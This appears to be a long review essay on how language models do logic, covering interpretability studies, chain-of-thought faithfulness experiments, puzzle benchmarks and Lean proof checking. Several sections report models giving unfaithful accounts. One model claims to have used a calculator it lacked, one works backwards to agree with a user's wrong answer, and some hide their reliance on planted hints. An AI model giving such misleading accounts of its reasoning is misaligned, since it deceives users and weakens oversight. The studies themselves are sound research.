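Chan and colleagues restrict their argument to base models. They think it is fair to treat a model's output as an attempt at a correct answer once the model has been trained on examples meant to show requests answered well, or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They warn against assuming that biases or circuits found in base models carry over to either kind of model. One objection is that developers now mix instructions and worked solutions into the training text for base models, which makes the distinction less clear. Chan and colleagues reply that this text still includes plenty of bad reasoning that nobody has tried to remove.

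Rewarding correct answers is still different from rewarding valid reasoning. The two nearly coincide in a long calculation, where an invalid step usually makes the answer wrong, but a guess on a yes-or-no question earns the reward half the time. Later training also leaves some earlier biases in place. GPT-4o, which had a great deal of later training, still rejected about a fifth of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions in the Japanese test of syllogisms. The position paper gives good reason to distrust conclusions about reasoning drawn from base models alone, but it doesn't show that later training replaces the underlying mechanisms.

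### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) is one of the studies that Chan and colleagues criticise for using base models. Kim and colleagues looked for the circuit that completes syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The prompt was "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the model succeeded if it gave C a higher probability than B.

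Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on this prompt and then on a corrupted version, in which a new letter replaced the second B, breaking the link between the premises. They then copied the activations of one component from the intact run into the corrupted one. If the output moved back towards C, that component carried information the model needed. Most of these components were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

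Given "All A are B" and "All B are C", the model at first favours B, the wrong letter, to complete "All A are". Some early attention heads match "A are" with the same words in the first premise and promote B, which came next there. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice, and a head in a middle layer then suppresses it. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where the model comes to favour it over B. Performance fell when Kim and colleagues disabled these heads, but the model could still do the task when they disabled all the others instead. The result held when they replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "Each A is B".

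Kim and colleagues call this a form of error correction and note that an expert would apply abstract rules instead. The circuit closely resembles the name circuit, which also suppresses whatever has appeared twice. It probably has little to do with validity. "All A are B" is one of the premises and so follows from them, which means the circuit favors an informative conclusion over a repetition. Kim and colleagues tried 15 forms of syllogism, all of them valid, so they did not test whether the model would also write C after "All A are B. All C are B", where "all A are C" doesn't follow. The model scored above 60 percent on only four of the 15. For the premises "All C are B" and "No A are B", it preferred the expected ending, "no A are C", to a repeat of the second premise only 4 percent of the time.

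With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was enough by itself only when the premises were true. When they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond," other heads evidently contributed, and Kim and colleagues think that these heads carry knowledge about the world. Kim and colleagues also replaced the subject (here, "pilots"), which should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" or "people". This changed the preference by 0.35 percent on average with letters, but by 300 percent with real words, where the size of the change varied widely between arguments. In this small model, content effects seem to come partly from extra heads that interfere with a mechanism that works on letters. This is compatible with the overlap that Bertolazzi and colleagues found between the directions for "valid" and "plausible" in larger models.

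Similar suppression appears in Pythia and Llama models with 0.4 to 1 billion parameters, and in a different position in Qwen2.5. GPT-2 Medium kept almost the same activation patterns after further training on argumentative texts. This is some evidence that later training can leave a circuit intact, but this training did not use instructions or checkable answers.

Models can also copy patterns that are more abstract than those in these examples. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) describes early heads that convert tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern over those variables, and late heads look up the token that the predicted variable stands for. A model that copies a pattern of variables can apply it to words it has never seen in that pattern,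 which is much of what logicians mean by the form of an argument.

### Facts, expression and question

Larger models with later training seem to process simple logic in an orderly way. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Qwen3 models and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and ends with "C is", which the model has to complete immediately. The problems covered 11 rules of propositional logic, and about half required an intermediate value.

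Chen and colleagues replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time, to see which layers depended on that part. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, replacing the expression in middle layers, and replacing the question in late layers. The order was the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text. On harder problems, the late layers depended more on the original facts (average correlation 0.45 between difficulty and this dependence), perhaps because the model could not carry all the information forward.

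They also sorted attention heads into three groups: those that mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, those that gather information within a part, and those that look up the truth values. Disabling 64 heads drawn from all three groups cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96.6 to 52.2 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Disabling heads outside the groups did little harm in the Qwen3 models but serious harm in Mistral, so the grouping explains less about Mistral.

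Reading the values, then the formula, then the question is a sensible way to evaluate an expression, and it is closer to the steps of the norm than GPT-2's suppression of a repeated letter. But attention heads only move information, so something else has to work out that "not A or not B" is true when B is false. That probably happens in the MLP layers, the network's other main components. Chen and colleagues say they don't know what those layers compute, so the step that would be the inference itself is still unexplained.

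The choice of problems also limits the finding. Each prompt was paired with another in which one changed fact reversed the answer, and the analysis included only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models did so on about 75 percent of pairs, but Llama and Mistral did so on 35 to 38 percent. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time, so some of the correct answers analysed for Llama and Mistral may have been lucky guesses.

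### Symbols in a list of numbers

An old objection to neural networks as models of thought is that logic needs structured symbols, and a network has only lists of numbers. Adding a list for each word in "cats chase dogs" gives the same total as for "dogs chase cats". In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed avoiding this by combining each word with its role. One version of the formula is

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

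Here *f* is the list for a word, *r* is the list for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. "Cats" therefore contributes something different to the total as a subject than as an object. W reshapes the total and *b* shifts it; both are additions to the basic formula.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks develop this structure without anyone building it in. They fitted the formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks, including arithmetic and syllogisms, and then replaced the model's activations for the problem with the formula's output. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. They could also edit one symbol at a time. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's encoding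 of the 3 and added its encoding of an 8 in the same role, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Edits of 31 kinds worked 90 percent of the time on average.

This is strong evidence that a language model can represent the form of an argument. It is weaker evidence about inference, because the formula describes how the model stores a problem, not what the model does with it. GPT-OSS-20b got 24 percent of the syllogisms wrong although it encoded the premises in this orderly way. The experimenters also had to propose the roles themselves before fitting the formula. Because some edits failed, McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model is approximately but not exactly symbolic.

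### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this process in a commercial model. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement network that approximately reproduces the model's activations with 30 million features, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a partial map of how the features influenced one another and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement network, they checked it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

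Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it name something other than a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state, which the prompt never mentions, on the way to the answer.

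The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Both routes lead to the same answer, so test scores can't distinguish them. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined, so many answers are poorly described as either reasoning or recall alone.

The model can also infer an unstated diagnosis and use it to decide what to ask. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name, were active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had represented as alternatives.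 In a less reassuring case, the model asked about chest pain for a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, partly because features for a blocked heart artery were active, though his listed symptoms barely supported that diagnosis.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a kind of memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The usual school method is instead to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add the tens.

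When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a correct way to add, but it isn't what the model did. The model presumably learned to explain addition from written explanations and learned the method it uses from training on the answers.

The model also uses the feature for "6 plus 9" outside arithmetic problems. The feature helps predict the end time of an astronomical measurement from its start time and usual length, and the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. These varied uses show that the mechanism is more than a memorised answer to one sum.

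In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced how four models compute expressions like 3 + (6 − 2). The models gathered the numbers at the last position in the text and produced the result there, rather than working through the expression position by position, bracket first, as a pupil would. For some types of expression, however, an intermediate result such as the 4 became readable in that position's activations before the final 7 replaced it, so the steps still occurred in order across the network's layers.

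### Three written calculations

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote in a chain of thought with what it computed. One example required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as it had written, so the written step was faithful.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and gave a number. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a calculation in their graph of the model's internal computation and think the model guessed, but the graph is incomplete and could have missed a calculation.

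In the last example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine, so that the chain would end at the user's answer. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's answer, the model's calculation changed to match. In the square root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

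Reasoning backwards from a goal is not always a fault. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word, and they influenced the words leading up to it. The cosine case is a problem because the model worked back from the answer to get 0.8, but its text presented 0.8 as a reason for the answer.

These findings show only that the mechanisms occur in some cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model used the hint at all. Measuring how often models write false reasoning would require larger tests than these three examples.

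### How much a model can do without writing

If a model could do almost no reasoning without writing, its written steps would have to contain most of its reasoning. The evidence on how much models can do without writing has changed quickly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts, so that they could not have seen the combined answers before, and then asking questions that required two facts. Without writing anything, the models failed to combine two new facts but could succeed when one was new and they already knew the other from ordinary text.

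Newer models are better at combining facts they know without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions right and 34 percent of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent, but still did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every release. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, so the best current models probably score higher.

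Recalling a fact by way of an intermediate one seems to need a great deal of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models recalled a person's birth year at least 99 percent of the time when one step was enough, but most were close to guessing when they had to go through an intermediate person. Only the largest model, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

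Part of the difficulty in all these tests is recalling the facts, and smaller models manage more when the prompt supplies them. Without writing any steps, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 87 percent of the true-or-false problems by Chen and colleagues when the facts came before the expression, and 74 percent when the expression came first. The reasoning in all these tests is far shorter than a mathematical proof, so hard problems still require written steps. But a model also computes internally before writing each token. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that takes two steps of reasoning for each written one could reason twice as deeply in a chain of the same length. The text would then leave out half the steps.

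### Is it deduction?

Suppose a model reliably gives valid conclusions, but by estimating, looking things up and suppressing repeated words. It is debatable whether that is deduction.

The best argument that a model can deduce an answer without working through each step is that people do much the same. An adult who adds 6 and 9 remembers the answer, 15, rather than deriving it from axioms. According to the erotetic theory, people reach valid and invalid conclusions by the same procedure, which contains no rules of logic. Harman's distinction between an argument and the activity that produces it also supports this view. If deduction required going through an argument's steps in order, people would seldom deduce anything.

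On the other hand, a reasoner who deduces a conclusion should draw it because it follows from the premises. The imaginary model with two circuits produces "Sam made dinner" from one set of premises as readily as "Ann had lunch" from another, though only one of these conclusions follows. Its answer agrees with logic only when it happens to get the right premises. People who use shortcuts can also often tell when one doesn't apply and switch to a slower method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition, it described a method it hadn't used, so its explanation wouldn't help find a fault in the method it did use.

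Kean et al. (2026) report, from brain scans and tests of people with severe aphasia, that distinct neural systems support language and logical reasoning in humans. This is a reason to doubt that human logic is just a use of language. But it doesn't rule out a network trained on text developing components for logic, any more than it rules out components for addition.

The argument from dependence seems right, but it counts only against insensitive methods, not against all shortcuts. Haiku, for example, adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its correct last digit. Different numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one answer is possible. This is not the method taught in school, but it is a correct way to add whenever the estimate is that close.

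The corresponding test for logic is to change an argument's form while keeping its words, and to change its words while keeping its form. The model's verdict should change with the form if validity does, and should never change with the words alone. GPT-2 Medium fails this test because its preferences shift with the subject matter. The larger models that Chen and colleagues studied responded correctly when a fact changed, but only on problems selected because the models had done so. People also fail when they reject a valid argument because its conclusion is unbelievable, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of deduction. By this standard, both people and models deduce in some cases and not in others, and a single correct answer can't show whether it was reached by deduction.

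## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

A chain of thought, unlike a bare answer, gives the reader steps to check. But valid steps may have had no effect on the answer, and steps that did affect it may not describe how the model computed it. Suppose a pupil copies an answer from the back of a textbook and then writes a correct derivation above it. The derivation didn't produce the answer and doesn't describe how the pupil got it. If another pupil makes a slip in the second line and carries it through to a wrong answer, the working is invalid, but it did produce the answer and accurately describes how the pupil reached it.

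A reader can judge from the text alone whether a chain of reasoning is valid. To find out whether the steps affect the answer, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes. It is harder still to tell whether the steps describe the model's computation, and this usually requires examining its activations. Lindsey and colleagues did so and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it explained a sum, but had added the numbers in a different way. Some researchers call a chain faithful if it affects the answer, and others only if it reflects the computation behind the answer, which explains part of their disagreement about how faithful models are.

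### Hints that the text leaves out

In the best-known early experiments, researchers planted hints in questions, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B, and checked whether a model that followed the hint also mentioned it. Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models argued for the suggested answer without acknowledging the suggestion. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

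These tests detect only whether a chain leaves out the hint. A chain that does so can still contain steps that the model used, and few real questions come with a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test without hints, in which models answered "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes said yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate reached 13 percent among production models, but was only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The cause is probably a bias towards "yes" or "no", like the one that distorted the tests of words such as "probably", though the evidence for this is preliminary. The same study found chains on hard mathematics problems in which subtly invalid steps made a guess look like a proof.

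### Planting an error in the chain

Jia and Mu tested whether the steps affect the answer by altering one step, deleting everything after it and having the model continue from there. They used chains of at least three steps that Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, had written before giving a correct answer. In some edits they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. In others they confidently stated a wrong answer, ruled out the right one or contradicted a fact. The altered step came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain.

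Jia and Mu then used another language model to help sort 21,238 continuations into three groups: those where the model ignored the error and still reached the right answer, those where it pointed out the error and corrected it, and those where it followed the error to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentages.

| Test | Accuracy before editing | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
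|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The model followed the error more often on tests that were harder for it. The pattern also held across the subjects of the knowledge test, which all used the same multiple-choice format and the same kinds of edit. Gemma followed the error in 7.5 percent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 percent in global facts.

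The comparison between tests was flawed because only the school arithmetic chains had received wrong numbers, while the others had received wrong assertions. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Wrong assertions in school arithmetic misled the model 6.5 percent of the time, not much more than wrong numbers had. Wrong numbers in a harder arithmetic task misled it 64.5 percent of the time. In their statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8 percent. The type of error still mattered on the harder task, where wrong assertions misled the model only 18.6 percent of the time, 46 points less often than wrong numbers did.

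Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and followed errors more often on each, up to 65.5 percent of the time on hard reasoning. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 followed errors only 16.8 percent of the time on hard reasoning, even though it was the least accurate of the three models. Reasoning training seems to make a model more likely to recover from errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) likewise found reasoning models mostly robust to such edits, though the edits made them somewhat less efficient. Larger models are also more robust. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the reasoning chains of 13 models and found that arithmetic errors reduced accuracy by 50 to 60 percent in small models and much less in large ones. Superfluous steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6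 percent, even in the smallest models.

The 40.9 percent figure for hard reasoning is probably too high. Two people relabelled a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44 percent under the original labels. The scoring program had misread some correct answers as wrong. The order of the tests stayed the same after relabelling, with 15 percent for knowledge questions and none for school arithmetic. The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it is much less reliable. The share of recoveries counted as "ignored" ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the grading model.

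All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The edits were also artificial, since no model would spontaneously write, in the middle of a sound argument, that the answer is clearly something else. But Jia and Mu point out that a model encounters wrong steps it didn't write when a software tool returns a bad result or a retrieved document contains a mistake.

A low rate of following planted errors is also ambiguous, because the model may be ignoring its text or reading it critically. Following an error shows that the text affects the answer, but it is a failure by the norms of inference, because the altered step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A careful person who finds a mistake in their own notes corrects it, and the correction doesn't show that the notes played no part in their thinking. Jia and Mu call the chains on easy tasks "decorative", which fits only a model that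 ignores its text.

### Replacing activations and leaving the words alone

If changing a word in the written reasoning changes the answer, the model may only be reacting to the inconsistency in the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore altered the model's activations instead of the text. Their problems were chains of two to six lookups among invented words, so no model could know the answers from training. The model wrote down the word it reached at each lookup. The researchers also ran a parallel version in which one lookup led to a different word. They copied the activations for that word into the original run, at the place where the model had stated the corresponding step. If the model was using that step, its answer should change to the word that the parallel version implied.

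Inserting activations at the chosen place in Qwen3-4B changed the answer as predicted 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when the same activations went into a random place. Rewriting the word in the text changed the answer 88.2 percent of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the steps matter, by about 11 points overall and 20 points on the shortest problems.

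Some of that gap probably arises because replacing activations at a single layer evidently misses some real effects. As a check, the researchers replaced the activations for the relevant fact in the prompt itself, and only 83 percent of the answers changed, so the method could hardly have matched the 88.2 percent. By either measure, most of the steps Qwen3-4B wrote carried information it later used.

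The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less, and its rate fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six. Qwen3-4B's rate hardly changed with length. Jia and Mu, by contrast, had found that the text had more influence on harder problems. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to determine how much the text matters, and a weak model may write steps it can't use.

### Computing the answer while writing

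The strongest evidence that written steps can reflect the computation comes from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026). In a typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model must find A. It writes that B is 5, substitutes 5 for B, and gets 6. Kudo and colleagues examined when the values of A and B first appear in the model's activations. If the 6 were already there before the model wrote anything, the written steps might have played no part in computing it.

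Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each value from the activations at every position and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe identified A correctly 17.9 percent of the time and B 50.5 percent. Once the model was writing, the figures rose to at least 97 percent, and each value became readable shortly before it appeared in the text. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

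A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also copied activations from a run on a different problem. Copying them into the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while copying them into the original question had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B had partly computed B while processing the question, but it took the value from its written steps instead. Each step depended mainly on the equation just before it or on the most recent place where a needed value appeared.

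In these problems, the written reasoning affected the answer and showed the order in which the model computed it. It did not show how the model got from 2 + 3 to 5, a step that may involve the kind of parallel estimates that Haiku used. The problems were tiny and artificial, and each prompt included three worked examples in the exact format the model was to follow.

The result casts doubt on the idea that written reasoning doesn't affect the answer on easy problems. The sums were very easy, and the models solved nearly all of them, but they still relied on what they had written. When Gemma got past a planted error in school arithmetic, it may have only redone the wrong step from the original question. That doesn't show it would have ignored a correct step.

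### Which steps matter, and whether a reader can tell

Even if a chain as a whole affects the answer, many of its steps may not. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by running the model 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

advantage = P(same final answer, starting after the step) − P(same final answer, starting before it).

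In one geometry problem, a model wrote two sentences that look equally important on the page but had different effects on the probability of its eventual answer. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up and should check again, which left the probability unchanged. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent because those coordinates did contain a wrong sign.

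With thinking off, only 1.8 percent of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on a set of mathematics problems changed the probability by more than 10 points. The share was even smaller with thinking on. Chains on hard competition problems almost always had at least one such step, while those on easy problems often had none, which agrees with Jia and Mu's finding about difficulty.

A step can have an advantage of zero even when the answer depends on it. If the model would write an equivalent step in almost every run, writing it in this one adds nothing to the probability of the answer. Du and colleagues make this point with the example of a model evaluating a logical expression part by part. For the same reason, one of their conclusions seems too strong. With thinking on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 percent, and they infer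 that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But each of those runs still included a full chain of thought, so the figure shows that the model reliably reaches the answer by writing, not that it has the answer at the start.

Du and colleagues then asked whether language models could identify the important steps by reading the text. The best model not trained for the task, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance but reached only about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that ceiling on chains that ended in wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 percent on chains that ended in right ones. Their success with wrong answers may come partly from an easy cue, since the decisive step in those chains was often the one that announced the answer. The study did not test people, so a good mathematician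 might do better.

The same measure can be applied to prompts with hints, as used in the older experiments. On questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, 58 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's chains contained at least one step that changed the probability of the answer, but only 15 percent did when the prompt included a hint. A chain can therefore mention the hint openly and still contribute almost nothing to the answer, because the hint has already settled it.

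A chain of thought can also omit concepts that the model uses to reach its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer, so the model was using them, but the chain did not always state the corresponding concepts.

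Hidden influences of this kind don't necessarily make an answer wrong. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) had a language model map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measured how much a model's answer depended on steps outside that support. Answers that depended more on these steps were consistently less certain, but not consistently less accurate. A mismatch between the written argument and the model's behaviour is therefore a reason to distrust the explanation, but the answer may still be correct.

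### When writing a proof helps

Writing steps usually improves answers, but there are exceptions even in pure logic. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, generated more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, each with a proof that it was true or false. The proofs are written in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a formal proof. They trained one version of each model to write the proof and then a verdict, and another to give the verdict immediately. They trained both versions on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

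Writing the proof helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but models that answered immediately did better when the statements were all of one narrow type. In one such family, the model only has to check whether a given formula appears in a list, which a network can do by direct comparison. The largest gap was on versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons), whose proofs can be exponentially long. A 7-billion-parameter model did as much as 50 percentage points worse on these when it had to write the proof first.

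Tong and colleagues found that the models that wrote proofs generally made fewer outright misjudgements. What hurt them on the long proofs was often that they never finished and so never gave a verdict. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the study by two of its authors, emphasises a different explanation, that long chains dilute the information needed for the answer. That explanation comes from a much simpler experiment with a one-layer network, which had to judge whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. If *B* is the number of chains, *D* their length and *H* the width of the network, the results were roughly:

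- accuracy on longer distances than in training: proportional to 1/*B*² for immediate answers, and constant with written steps
- greatest length the network could learn: *D* proportional to *H* for immediate answers, and to √*H* with written steps.

A network four times as wide could therefore handle chains four times as long when answering immediately, but only twice as long when writing the steps. Tong and colleagues present this as an analogy and warn that the larger models may fail for other reasons.

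They also replayed the written proofs in Lean and found that a correct verdict did not always come with a valid proof. Because a program checked both, this clearly shows that a correct answer does not guarantee that the reasoning above it is valid. The finding about long proofs is harder to generalise, because the models had learned to imitate fixed proofs produced by a mechanical search, including its dead ends. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning develops its own chain of reasoning, and may find a shorter route or learn when to stop.

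### The collapse on Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim that written reasoning fails on long problems comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023.

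Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero for both. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

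Part of the evidence was faulty because the models scored zero for failing to solve puzzles that had no solution. In another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. For larger groups, the boat held three people. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds *k* people can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across when *k* is 3 or less. The limit for a three-person boat is therefore five pairs, so every puzzle with six or more was impossible.

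*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, makes the same point and also questions the Tower of Hanoi result. Writing out a move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The reply concedes that this can't be the whole explanation, because most models failed before they reached 9 disks. It argues that models cut their answers short well before the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

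That success is weaker evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have recalled. But it still weakens the claim that they lacked a general method. The puzzles mostly tested whether the models could apply a method hundreds of times without a slip, which is a different ability from knowing the method. Nine disks take 511 moves, or about 5,110 tokens. If a model got one token in a thousand wrong and never corrected itself, it would complete the puzzle with probability 0.999⁵¹¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a sharp collapse. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which remains the most interesting of Apple's findings.

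Later successes, such as the olympiad gold medals that Quanta Magazine discusses alongside the collapse, are difficult to reconcile with a low limit on multi-step reasoning. But they don't show how a model would do on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. An olympiad proof has a moderate number of steps that are hard to find, while the puzzle takes 1,023 moves that are easy to find but long to write out. A model could therefore get much better at proofs and still lose track of its moves in the puzzle.

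## Conclusions that can be checked without trusting the model

A reader can judge a proof without knowing how anyone found it, even if a model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer. A proof meets the norm of deduction if every step follows from the stated assumptions or earlier steps. In Harman's terms, validity is a property of the product of reasoning, not of the activity.

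This helps only if someone can check the steps, and long proofs are hard for people to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map, using a proof that relied partly on a computer calculation. Georges Gonthier checked the theorem in 2005 with the proof assistant Rocq, in about 60,000 lines, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts. Mathematicians can also be unsure of their own work. According to a presentation on the Lean proof assistant's website (2026), Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with one proof, still had small doubts about it, and in 2020 challenged others to formalise it.

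### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step against a short list of rules. The kernel rejects any step that breaks a rule, so readers can trust a proof it accepts even if the person or language model that wrote it is very unreliable. Only the kernel has to be correct, and it is small enough for experts to inspect. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean in 2013, and more than 750 contributors have since written over 270,000 checked theorems that new proofs can use.

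Here is modus ponens in two lines of Lean:

```
theorem shop (P Q : Prop) (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : P) : Q :=
  h₁ h₂
```

The first line states that for any propositions P and Q, given a proof h₁ that P implies Q and a proof h₂ of P, Q follows. The second line proves this by applying h₁ to h₂, written "h₁ h₂". This works because Lean treats a proof of "if P, then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel confirms that h₁ takes a proof of P, that h₂ is one, and that the result is a proof of Q.

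If h₂ is instead a proof of Q and the goal is P, the second line fails, because h₁ needs a proof of P and h₂ isn't one. Most of the base models that Chan and colleagues tested completed this invalid form. P and Q can stand for anything, so the plausibility of a conclusion cannot affect the result of the check.

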